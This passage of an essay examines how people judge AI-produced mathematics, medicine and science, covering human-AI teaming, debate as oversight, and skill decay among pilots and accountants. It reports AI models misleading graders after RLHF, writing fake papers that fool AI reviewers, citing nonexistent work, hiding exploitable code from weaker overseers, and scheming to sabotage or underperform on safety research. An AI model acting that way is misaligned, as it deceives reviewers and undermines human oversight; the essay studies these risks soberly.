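Most AI-written mathematics does not come with a formal proof of its main result, so people still have to look for errors. The First Proof project, run by a group of mathematicians, shows how much work this can be. In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), they published ten questions from their own unfinished papers and challenged anyone to answer them with AI. They had already solved each question with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but had kept the solutions off the internet.

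An answer can be hard to mark even when you have a solution in front of you, because a question can have several correct proofs. If an AI finds a different one, the marker has to follow the new argument on its own terms. Moskowitz writes in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers found some of the first answers "nearly impossible to vet".

The mistakes were also unlike human ones. An AI would cite a published result as if it were stronger than it was, or make a crucial error deep inside a tedious calculation. In *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026), Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, described the reaction: nobody who understood all these words could have made this mistake. Referees normally take command of a field's language as a sign that the writer is competent. AI uses that language well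 even when its argument is wrong, so a referee who relies on this sign will check less carefully when more care is needed.

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers brought 30 specialists together for two days to mark 39 answers. At least two specialists marked each answer, without knowing which system had written it. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that specialists would normally take half a year or more to review a proof. A third round followed in October.

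| Round | Who checked the answers | Questions solved by at least one system | Questions solved by the best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Mathematicians, in informal online discussion | About 8, some only partly | 6, one of them disputed |
| June 2026 | 30 specialists over two days | 7 | 6 or 7 |
| October 2026 | 30 specialists over two days | 10 | 9 |

The questions and rules changed between rounds, so the table is only a rough measure of progress. But AI clearly got better at finding proofs, and improved less at explaining them. In the June report, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the referees repeatedly describe answers that set out the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. In some answers, the AI wrote that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result.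 Tao describes the same fault, which makes errors harder to find and proofs harder to learn from. Even some correct answers took a mathematician hours to decipher. In October, First Proof (2026) reported that a third of the best system's answers still got a negative average score for exposition.

Lauren Williams, another organiser, called marking AI answers "kind of a painful, thankless task". A formal version of each answer would have spared the referees much of the search for errors. They would still have had to decide whether the argument was new, whether it credited earlier work, and whether anyone could learn from it. Several answers to one question borrowed phrases from the question-setter's earlier paper, sometimes line by line, without citing it. Someone who didn't know that paper could easily have thought the argument original.

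The organisers chose specialists in the area of each question to mark the answers, and these specialists presumably prove theorems of that kind themselves. They did not ask anyone else to mark the same answers, so we can't tell from the project whether a well-read outsider, like Collins among the physicists, would have done as well.

### What is a proof for?

How much the Riemann proof leaves to do depends on what a proof is for. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. For most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that made it true, and others could then use those ideas. A proof also let people believe a theorem without trusting anyone, because in principle they could check it themselves. If all we know is that a computer accepted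 17 million lines, we are trusting a report, as we do with a measurement made in someone else's laboratory, and mathematics has lost what set it apart from other sciences.

There is a good reply to the part about trust. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the checker. (Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.) Mathematicians have also lived with proofs too long to survey since Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that their program was transparent even though the whole proof was too long to read, because it followed the rules a mathematician would have used by hand. Modern AI models often aren't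 transparent in this sense. But in the Riemann case, ordinary programs with known rules checked the proof that an opaque model had found, so the model's opacity gives us no reason to doubt the theorem.

This reply does not supply the missing insight, which some mathematicians expect to come later. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay about OpenAI's proof on the equations of fluid flow, Scott Armstrong and Timothy Gowers reportedly hold that people will still understand proofs, but a few weeks after they have them instead of before. This is plausible for that proof, which ran to 166 pages. It is much less certain for the 60,000-page Riemann proof, although Alpöge himself bets that most of it is unnecessary.

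The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which has more than 2,600 signatories and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, makes the broader claim that mathematics produces not only results but also "understanding, clarity, and judgment" in the people who do it. They often develop these through research they direct themselves. People need this understanding to use mathematics and to ask worthwhile new questions. If mathematicians only collected theorems, they could end up unable to tell which ones mattered or what to ask next. The declaration warns that automation could permanently destroy some of this understanding, and that the threats often affect students and early-career mathematicians most.

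Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is more hopeful. He told Howlett to imagine a library that contains every possible proof. Mathematicians could add nothing to it, but Litt says his job would not change, because his job is to understand things. This is a good answer to the fear that mathematicians will have nothing to do, but it assumes they can already read proofs. The concern in the declaration is about people who would have to learn to read proofs in that library, without ever having needed to find one themselves.

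Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, was in the working group that wrote the declaration, which also defends mathematicians' freedom to choose their own questions. If technology companies do much of the research, they may favour questions that suit their machines over questions that experts think are deep. Experts' judgement would then matter less, even if it were as good as ever. So far, AI has won most attention by solving problems that mathematicians chose long ago, so the danger is greater for future questions.

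Other mathematicians put the results first. Hales cares that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilisation, and a formal proof serves that purpose whether or not anyone enjoys reading it. Pagel points out that mathematicians have spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of those theorems now hold without the "if", and people can use them without knowing why the hypothesis is true. *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) asks whether it would be so bad if AI helped settle the other great open problems, and urges mathematicians to take charge of the technology instead of fighting it.

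This view is strongest when people were unsure of the answer before the proof. Hardly anyone doubted the Riemann hypothesis, which computers had confirmed for the first 12 trillion relevant cases. Pagel therefore considers its truth almost the least interesting thing about the proof. The most valuable part would be the new links between branches of mathematics that are probably somewhere in the code, though nobody knows where. Tao adds that many applications become possible only after mathematicians have digested the theory behind them, and that AI systems learned their mathematics from what this work produced. So even someone who only wants more theorems has a reason to want people to understand the existing ones.

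### Losing understanding and losing skill

A field can lack understanding without anyone in it having lost a skill. Mathematicians don't understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they never did, and those who could find an error in a proof before Alpöge's announcement could still find one afterward. Mathematicians could also gain understanding and lose the skill. AI could one day write a lucid explanation of every known theorem for a generation of mathematicians who enjoy reading them but cannot find the mistake in a new proof. A good exposition of the Riemann proof would supply the missing understanding, but mathematicians who have lost a skill need practice.

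Digesting proofs might provide some of that practice. Anyone who turns part of the Riemann proof into a readable paper will have to work out which steps matter and why, which will probably make them a better judge of proofs. If AI writes the paper too, readers may not go through the kind of struggle that taught Tao to follow Bourgain, much as the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned less when AI spared them the errors. But nobody has shown that this happens to mathematicians, and Tao's experience is a single case.

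The evidence that mathematicians are losing skill comes from testimony rather than measurement, and some of it isn't about skill. Jeremy Avigad reports in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026) that the people he talks to worry less about losing their jobs than about how AI will change the experience of doing mathematics. Tao wants tight restrictions on AI in the training of young mathematicians because, he argues, correct homework is not the goal of training. The Leiden Declaration warns of harm to the same group. These people know the field well and may be right, but they are making predictions. The Turkish experiment did measure learning in mathematics, but only in high-school students.

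First Proof tested AI systems and not the people who marked their answers, so we don't know how often its referees missed an error. Experts disagreed about whether one of Google's answers in the first round was correct, so some of them must have been wrong.

Testing referees or research trainees with planted errors would work unusually well in mathematics, because researchers could take an argument that a computer has verified, plant an error in the readable version, and know exactly what the reader ought to find. Nearly all of today's mathematicians trained before AI could prove research-level theorems, so testing them now would mainly provide a baseline. That baseline will be harder to get once a generation has trained with AI.

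## What do human judges add when AI is better than they are?

Testing referees for lost skill makes sense only if their judgement is worth having. If AI does and reviews research better than people can, a human judge may mostly add mistakes, and science would lose little if people forgot how to judge. Medicine provides the best evidence for this objection, because researchers can compare doctors and AI on cases with known answers.

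### A machine that outscores doctors

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared doctors with its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system uses several AI agents that work together much like a panel of doctors, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. According to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the study, the doctor or the AI chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case supplies the answers.

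MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors found it in 36% with access to textbooks and online references, and in 22% without it. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

The doctors were generalists working alone, and in practice they would refer many of these patients to a specialist. The simulation also can't show whether patients would be better off. But other researchers have found that AI does better than doctors on real cases too. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model that read emergency patients' records gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*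 (2026) points out that the model worked from text alone, whereas doctors also learn from images, sounds and the way a patient behaves.

Microsoft's scores compare the AI with doctors who worked without it. They don't show what would happen if a doctor reviewed the AI's diagnosis and could overrule it, which would be a hard job. Suppose the AI is right in 83 of 100 cases. The reviewer can help only by correcting some of the 17 wrong answers. A reviewer who overrules 5% of the right answers adds about four errors, and so must correct about a quarter of the wrong answers just to match the AI's accuracy without review.

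If the AI is right in 99 of 100 cases, the same reviewer changes about five correct answers to wrong ones and has only one error to correct. The results get worse even if the reviewer catches that error. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. If the AI's one error would kill a patient and the reviewer's five would each lead to an unnecessary scan, a reviewer who catches the fatal error is still worth having.

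### What happens when people check a better AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026).

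Adding the AI improved the result by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. AI has improved a lot since these experiments, so it will now be better than people more often.

One problem is that people don't know when to listen to the AI. In a randomised study of 227 radiologists, described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, an AI was better than 78% of them at telling which X-rays showed disease. Yet giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. According to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as separate evidence, even though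 they and the AI had often used the same information.

The mammogram readers described earlier made the opposite mistake by going along with an AI that had missed a cancer. A better AI can make this problem worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read job applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. A perfectly rational person would never do worse with the AI's advice, but someone who misjudges how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own can do worse as the AI improves.

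One exception is *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which people answered quiz questions in teams with AI. The people alone got slightly more than a third right, and picking the best AI on each team would have given about three quarters, but the teams got 81.7%. People rarely overruled the AI with an answer of their own, so much of their contribution seems to have been recognising good answers. That is easier with a quiz answer, which people may remember once they see it, than with a new scientific claim.

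### How good does a weaker judge have to be?

A weaker judge can improve a stronger one's decisions if the two make different mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to use this. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without AI advice. For a question with two possible answers, this is a majority vote of one AI and two people.

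Suppose an AI and two people decide by majority vote. The AI is right 90% of the time, each person is right 75% of the time, and all three make their mistakes independently. Both people are right in 56.25% of cases (0.75 × 0.75). Exactly one of them is right in another 37.5%, where the AI has the deciding vote and is right 90% of the time, which adds 33.75%. The majority is therefore right in 90% of cases, the same as the AI alone.

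So two people who are each right slightly more than 75% of the time can improve on an AI that is much better than either of them. Below 75%, they make the result worse, and it is best to ignore them. If the AI is right 99% of the time, each person has to be right about 91% of the time. Losing skill could therefore matter more as AI improves, because a small decline could turn a useful judge into a harmful one. Eventually the AI may be so good that no pair of people can reach the threshold. A larger panel would lower the threshold, provided that its members' mistakes were also independent.

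Berger and colleagues compared this method with the usual one, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as spotting skin cancer and fake videos. The independent method was more accurate in all ten, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. People who saw the AI's advice after forming their own view accepted it only 34% of the time.

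The method depends on people who can do the task themselves. In three comparisons, it did worse than showing people the AI's advice with an explanation. All three involved detecting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time. Less accurate people gained 17 points over the usual method when the second judge was one of the most accurate, and lost about a point when the second judge was one of the least accurate. A journal could use the same arrangement, with an AI and a junior referee reading each paper separately and a senior referee settling disagreements. By Berger and colleagues' figures, the second judge would be needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

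### Do people see what AI misses?

The calculation assumed independent mistakes. A common argument for human judges is that AI systems can't give each other an independent check, because two models that learned from much the same text may share a blind spot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

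Letting models debate each other doesn't remove the problem. Richardson and colleagues cite work showing that debate among similar models adds little to a simple majority vote, because on average the discussion doesn't change their beliefs. A journal that replaced three human referees with three AI models might therefore get closer to one opinion than three.

People won't necessarily notice what the models miss, because some cases mislead both. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared predictions by people and by language models about future events and the results of social science studies. The human and model errors were positively correlated, so when the model guessed too high, people tended to as well. Telling the model to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Berger and colleagues saw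 something similar. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss.

Byun and Wilder also show why this is awkward for science. A researcher can easily ask a model to predict the results of a thousand experiments, but has to run the experiments to learn how good the predictions are. Until then, the researcher can be sure of gaining from the model's advice only under fairly strict conditions. If the researcher and the model tend to make opposite errors, some way of using the advice is sure to help. If they tend to make similar errors, the advice is sure to help only if the model is good enough, and the researcher weak enough, to make up for the overlap.

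People therefore add most when they bring new evidence instead of another opinion on the same evidence. Someone who repeats a measurement with a different instrument can expose a mistake that every reader of the paper, human or AI, would have missed. This supports keeping people who can do experiments, at least until AI can also run the laboratory, but gives much less support to keeping people who only read papers.

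Expert readers sometimes catch what an AI has missed. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a computer scientist who asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem. The scientist noticed that the draft left out relevant earlier work and that a lemma, a smaller result used to prove the theorem, rested on a false assumption. Emami and colleagues think the process would probably have failed, or produced a misleading paper, without an expert. But this is one published success, and AI has since become much better at mathematics.

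### When a good paper no longer looks different from a bad one

Developers train AI partly by rewarding answers that a grader approves of, which may teach it to give correct answers or merely convincing ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people prefer. People had a few minutes to check answers that a model gave before and after this training. The training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24% on questions about a text and 18% on programming problems.

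This is a good reason to doubt an AI's high marks when it was trained on the same kind of marking, but it doesn't by itself justify trusting people, since the human graders in this experiment were fooled. A human judge helps only by checking something that the training did not reward, which takes more knowledge and time than these graders had.

Referees face the same difficulty with writing, and not only in mathematics. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, analysed about 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. Papers with more complex language were more likely to be published in a journal later if they were written without AI, but less likely if they showed signs of AI writing. Publication is an imperfect measure of quality, and AI-detection software makes mistakes. Still, a referee who takes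 polished prose as a good sign is now likely to be misled.

References used to be a sign of care too. Emami and colleagues report that a later check found 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, found that more than 100 accepted papers cited work that doesn't exist. Checking a citation takes a minute, but neither the authors nor the referees had checked these, so human judges are not adding much here.

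AI reviewers also have serious weaknesses. For *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues built an AI system that wrote machine-learning papers without running any experiments. It used tricks such as claiming implausibly large improvements, comparing its method only with weak rivals and adding impressive statistics. Language models then reviewed the papers, and the researchers used real conference submissions to set the score needed for acceptance. With the most successful trick, the AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of the fake papers.

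The AI reviewers often wrote that a paper's results might not be genuine, then scored it high enough to be accepted anyway. When the researchers asked models directly to pick out the fake papers, the models did barely better than chance. Human referees did not review the same papers, so the experiment can't show that they would have done better, and newer models may be harder to fool. But it does show that a fluent review, like a fluent paper, is not a reliable sign of quality.

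### Deciding what a result is for

Even a perfect reviewer needs to know what the research is meant to achieve. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designs psychology experiments, runs them online with human volunteers and writes theories to explain the results. In one series of experiments, 359 people saw pairs of coin-flip sequences and chose the sequence in each pair that seemed more random. The system's theories predicted their choices much better than four theories based on the existing literature.

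The best new theory was also far more complicated. It had 17 adjustable numbers that applied to everyone and six more for each participant, while the most complicated older theory had seven in total. Prystawski and colleagues removed parts of their system's theories and found that much of the complexity was needed to fit the data. People should prefer the new theory for predicting choices, but they might reasonably prefer an older one if they want an explanation that can guide thinking about other problems. A more capable AI could describe this trade-off very clearly, but which theory to prefer depends on what people want from psychology.

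People also seem to add more when quality depends partly on what readers value. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, thirty health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. An estimated 53% of the explanations written by AI scored at least 4, compared with 65% of those written by doctors and 85% of AI drafts that doctors had revised. This was a small study at one hospital, but it fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised by MIT Sloan, that people and AI work together better when creating content than when making decisions.

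This defence of human judges is sound but limited, because the people who choose the aims, like the hospital board, don't need to be able to find flaws in the research. They will need some scientific knowledge to choose sensibly, since they can't ask for an explanation they don't know is possible. That knowledge is closer to the interactional expertise Collins acquired among the physicists than to laboratory skill.

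### Answering for the decision

A person also has to take responsibility when a hospital or regulator acts on research. Pennock made a similar argument about authors. Berger and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses.

But making someone responsible does not make them able to judge. Every one of those papers with invented citations had authors responsible for it. If a doctor who is right 36% of the time signs off a diagnosis by a system that is right 83% of the time, the signature establishes who is liable but does not make the diagnosis more accurate. It may even be irresponsible for that doctor to overrule the system.

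The responsible person could instead judge the system by its record. *The Industrialization of Research* compares AI science to a chess engine, which people trust because it wins, though even grandmasters can't always explain its moves. A hospital can judge an AI in much the same way if it later learns which diagnoses were right. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the AI's assessments with doctors' independent ones.

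Judging an AI by its track record works where results arrive quickly and someone counts them. Much of science has no result as clear as winning a game. An AI's record in finding new alloys is also weak evidence about whether its theory of ageing is right, so someone who knows the field has to decide which past cases are similar enough to count.

### Two AIs argue before a weaker judge

*Assisted judging* is meant to avoid the problem by using AI to help a person evaluate work they could not evaluate alone. The best-known method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each tries to expose mistakes in the other's case, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, so that the best way to win is to tell the truth.

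In the heart-drug study mentioned earlier, researchers adjusted for blood pressure measured after treatment. In a debate about the study, one AI might argue that the drug doesn't work. The other might reply that the adjustment hides part of the drug's effect, and point to the table that shows when nurses took the measurements. The judge would not have noticed this alone, but can check the table and follow the explanation. Debate reduces the skill that judging requires, but the judge still has to understand why the timing matters.

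The early experiments with human judges used reading comprehension. The debaters could see a long story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested arguments written by people and found that they did not help judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), skilled human debaters answered each other over several rounds. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

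Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, up from 60% without help. The accuracy of weaker AI models acting as judges rose from 48% to 76%. Debate raised both by 28 points, so it did not narrow the gap between better and worse judges.

These judges had the skill to read the text but no access to it. A judge of research more often lacks skill or background knowledge, which are harder to supply with a quotation. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, using weaker AI models as the judges. Debate clearly helped when the judge could not see a text. On tasks such as mathematics, where the judge saw everything but was less able than the debaters, results were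 mixed, and sometimes the judge did as well without debate.

A judge's existing beliefs also affect how much a debate helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims about subjects such as COVID-19. Compared with advice from a single AI, a debate improved accuracy by about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs but only about 5 for sceptics, who most needed correcting. A debate may therefore help a mis-skilled scientist less than one with an accurate picture of the field.

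In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how fast oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in several games and rated both sides on the scale used for chess players. With a gap of 400 points, at which the stronger chess player would score about ten points out of eleven, the overseers would succeed about 52% of the time in debate, where an opponent points out flaws. They would succeed only 10% of the time at catching code in which the stronger model had hidden a way to misuse it, because they had to find the flaw themselves. The overseers were models, so the figures may not carry over to people.

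Debate can also fail when nobody can find the flaw in an argument, a problem Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can build an argument from so many plausible steps that an honest opponent knows it must be wrong somewhere but can't say where. The judge then has only a vague objection to weigh against a detailed argument.

### Research on AI safety

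AI safety research is full of claims that nothing will go seriously wrong, which are the hardest kind to judge. Many people also hope to automate this research, including alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks people may need AI's help to do alignment research fast enough to keep up with AI.

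Carlsmith distinguishes between empirical and conceptual alignment research. An empirical project might test whether a new training method makes a model admit its mistakes more often. Other researchers can check the result by rerunning the experiment, as in any other science. A conceptual project might argue that a model that behaves well under supervision will keep behaving well once it is powerful enough to escape it. No experiment can test this directly without risking that the model misbehaves, and experts disagree about such arguments even when humans write them.

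Carlsmith suggests automating the empirical work first and using it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. For example, AI could run thousands of experiments on debate, or on methods for reading a model's internal workings, to give people better tools before they have to judge the harder arguments. The plan is reasonable because it starts where weak judges do the least harm. It depends on having time to finish the first stage before anyone relies on the second, and on lessons from testable questions applying to untestable ones.

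The plan also has to work even if some AI systems try to undermine it. Carlsmith worries about *scheming*, in which an AI pursues its own aims while pretending to cooperate. Such a system could sabotage safety research or quietly do it worse than it could. The shared blind spot is most dangerous when an AI reviewer comes from the same developer and has the same aims as the system it reviews, because it would then offer little protection.

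John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks a failure that needs no deception is more likely. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), published a few months before Carlsmith's essay, he argues that early AI systems doing research may produce "slop", work that looks convincing but is wrong in ways people can't see. A company might ask its AI how to make a more powerful system safe, get a plausible answer, find no mistake in it and go ahead. *BadScientist* and the experiment by Wen and colleagues give this fear some support, although neither involved safety research. Carlsmith's approach would help against slop only if the judges could recognise it when better tools pointed it out.

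A company could use planted errors to test its AI-assisted reviewers before letting them approve AI-written safety work. But someone has to design errors that resemble real ones, which requires experience of how AI systems fail.

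## How much practice keeps a professional's skill?

Other professionals already have to keep their experience fresh. Psychologists have measured how fast people lose skills they stop using, and regulators have set minimum amounts of practice for pilots and for the people who read mammograms.

### How fast skills fade

The earliest researchers on skill retention experimented on themselves. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes one who learned to type over 50 days, stopped for two years, and then practised again for 11 days. Another went back to the typewriter after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. People in these early studies had lost some skill when they returned, but they relearned it faster than they had first learned it. This fits Greengrass's prediction about doctors, although typing is very different from diagnosis.

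A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies on skills people had stopped practising. It compared people's performance at the end of training with their performance after a break. The table gives the average change in standard deviations, using the figures Tatel reproduces. A fall of one standard deviation would take an average trainee to about the 16th percentile of the newly trained group.

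| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

Longer breaks went with bigger losses overall, with a correlation of about 0.5. But the figures don't form a smooth curve, and people surely don't forget more in a fortnight than in three months. The likely reason is that different tasks were tested after different breaks. Half of the results come from breaks of a week or less, and only three from breaks of more than a year. (Tatel's text puts the loss after more than a year at 1.40, not 1.27.)

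The type of task mattered too. People lost an average of 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. The average loss was 1.02 when researchers scored accuracy and 0.33 when they scored speed. Real tasks, such as typing, showed almost the same loss as tasks invented for the laboratory. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, also found more decay on tasks with greater mental demands. Judging research is mental work that depends on accuracy, so these findings suggest that the skill is prone to decay.

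Tatel's own analysis covers only skills that involve movement, such as surgical technique. When Tatel limited the older studies to these skills, the expected decline over time was clearer. Accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations within a week, by 1.12 after six months to a year, and by 2.51 after more than a year. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer synthesis of 1,344 results from 457 reports, estimates the loss at 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about six and a half months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

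A steady monthly loss is a simplification. Tatel also tried curves, but those that fitted the accuracy data better implied that people improve at some point without practice, which makes little sense. Even after allowing for the length of the break, the accuracy results varied far more than chance would explain, so no single monthly rate describes every task.

These figures also measure loss from the end of training, and most people finish training before a skill becomes automatic, so a statistician with 20 years of experience will probably lose skill more slowly than someone who finished a course last month. The newer synthesis leaves out purely mental tasks, so we can't use it to estimate how long a scientist who has stopped running experiments will still notice a badly chosen control group.

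### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Flying combines physical and mental skills, so it allows a direct comparison between them. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising when something was wrong.

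Airline pilots today spend much of a flight watching computers fly the plane. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. The researchers varied how much help the pilots had from three systems: an autopilot, which moves the controls; a flight director, which shows the pilot how to move them; and a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and works through the route.

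Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, but the group still flew well without them. While approaching the airport area, the pilots strayed from one of 48 assigned courses and missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes. With full automation, they strayed from none of the courses and missed one altitude. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

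The pilots had much more trouble when they had to navigate by radio beacon, without the computer. All of them had learned this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, seven misjudged the point where a pilot who can't land must climb away, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a picture of the flight in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work".

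In the part of the experiment most like judging research, the researchers also switched off the warning system without telling the pilots and made instruments fail. In 47 of 48 cases, the pilot remarked that something was wrong. But when the altimeter in front of them was faulty, five of the 16 pilots never compared it with the others in the cockpit, and all five drifted off their altitude. Seven of the 11 who did compare them also drifted. A referee can fail in the same way, by noticing that a result looks odd but not working out why.

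About every two minutes during normal flight, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with full automation, and 7% of the time without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation mistakes (a correlation of 0.56) and struggled for longer when the airspeed readings failed (0.76).

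Casner and colleagues suggest that watching can preserve a skill if the watcher does some of the thinking. Airlines expect their crews to do this. When the computer works out where to begin the descent, for instance, the pilots are supposed to make their own rough calculation. If Casner and colleagues are right, pilots who skip that calculation would lose the skill. The explanation is plausible, but a correlation among 16 people is weak evidence for it, since pilots who were always weaker at navigation may also be more easily distracted. Nobody had tested these pilots before they spent years flying with automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost.

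Training did not clearly help either. Seven of the pilots at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher courses, and they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues think the courses may cover only a few familiar faults.

### Accountants who lost their software

The accountants mentioned at the start had even less practice than the pilots. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) studied a Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees. For more than a decade, specialised software had handled the company's fixed assets, which are equipment and other property kept for years. This included calculating depreciation, the share of an asset's cost that counts as an expense each year.

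In 2015 the company replaced its accounting systems with a more general one that did not automate this work. The accountants had to calculate depreciation themselves, usually in a spreadsheet. They had lost some of their expertise, had to relearn complex procedures, and thought they were likely to make mistakes. Mistakes mattered because accountants can be legally responsible for the tax reports they prepare.

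The researchers interviewed 16 people, but only three brought up the old software in the first round, and only two of those worked directly on fixed assets. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before or after the change. The study is good evidence that people can lose a working skill without noticing until they need it. It doesn't show whether doing the calculations by hand once a year would have prevented the loss.

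The team's later work suggests why the loss can go unnoticed for so long. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm that could no longer carry out an accounting process without its software. As people relied on the software more, they became complacent, paid less attention to what it did and checked its output less carefully. One accountant said that with automation you don't start to "contemplate the deep origin of things". Workers and managers did not necessarily notice that skills were disappearing.

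### Minimum practice in the rulebooks

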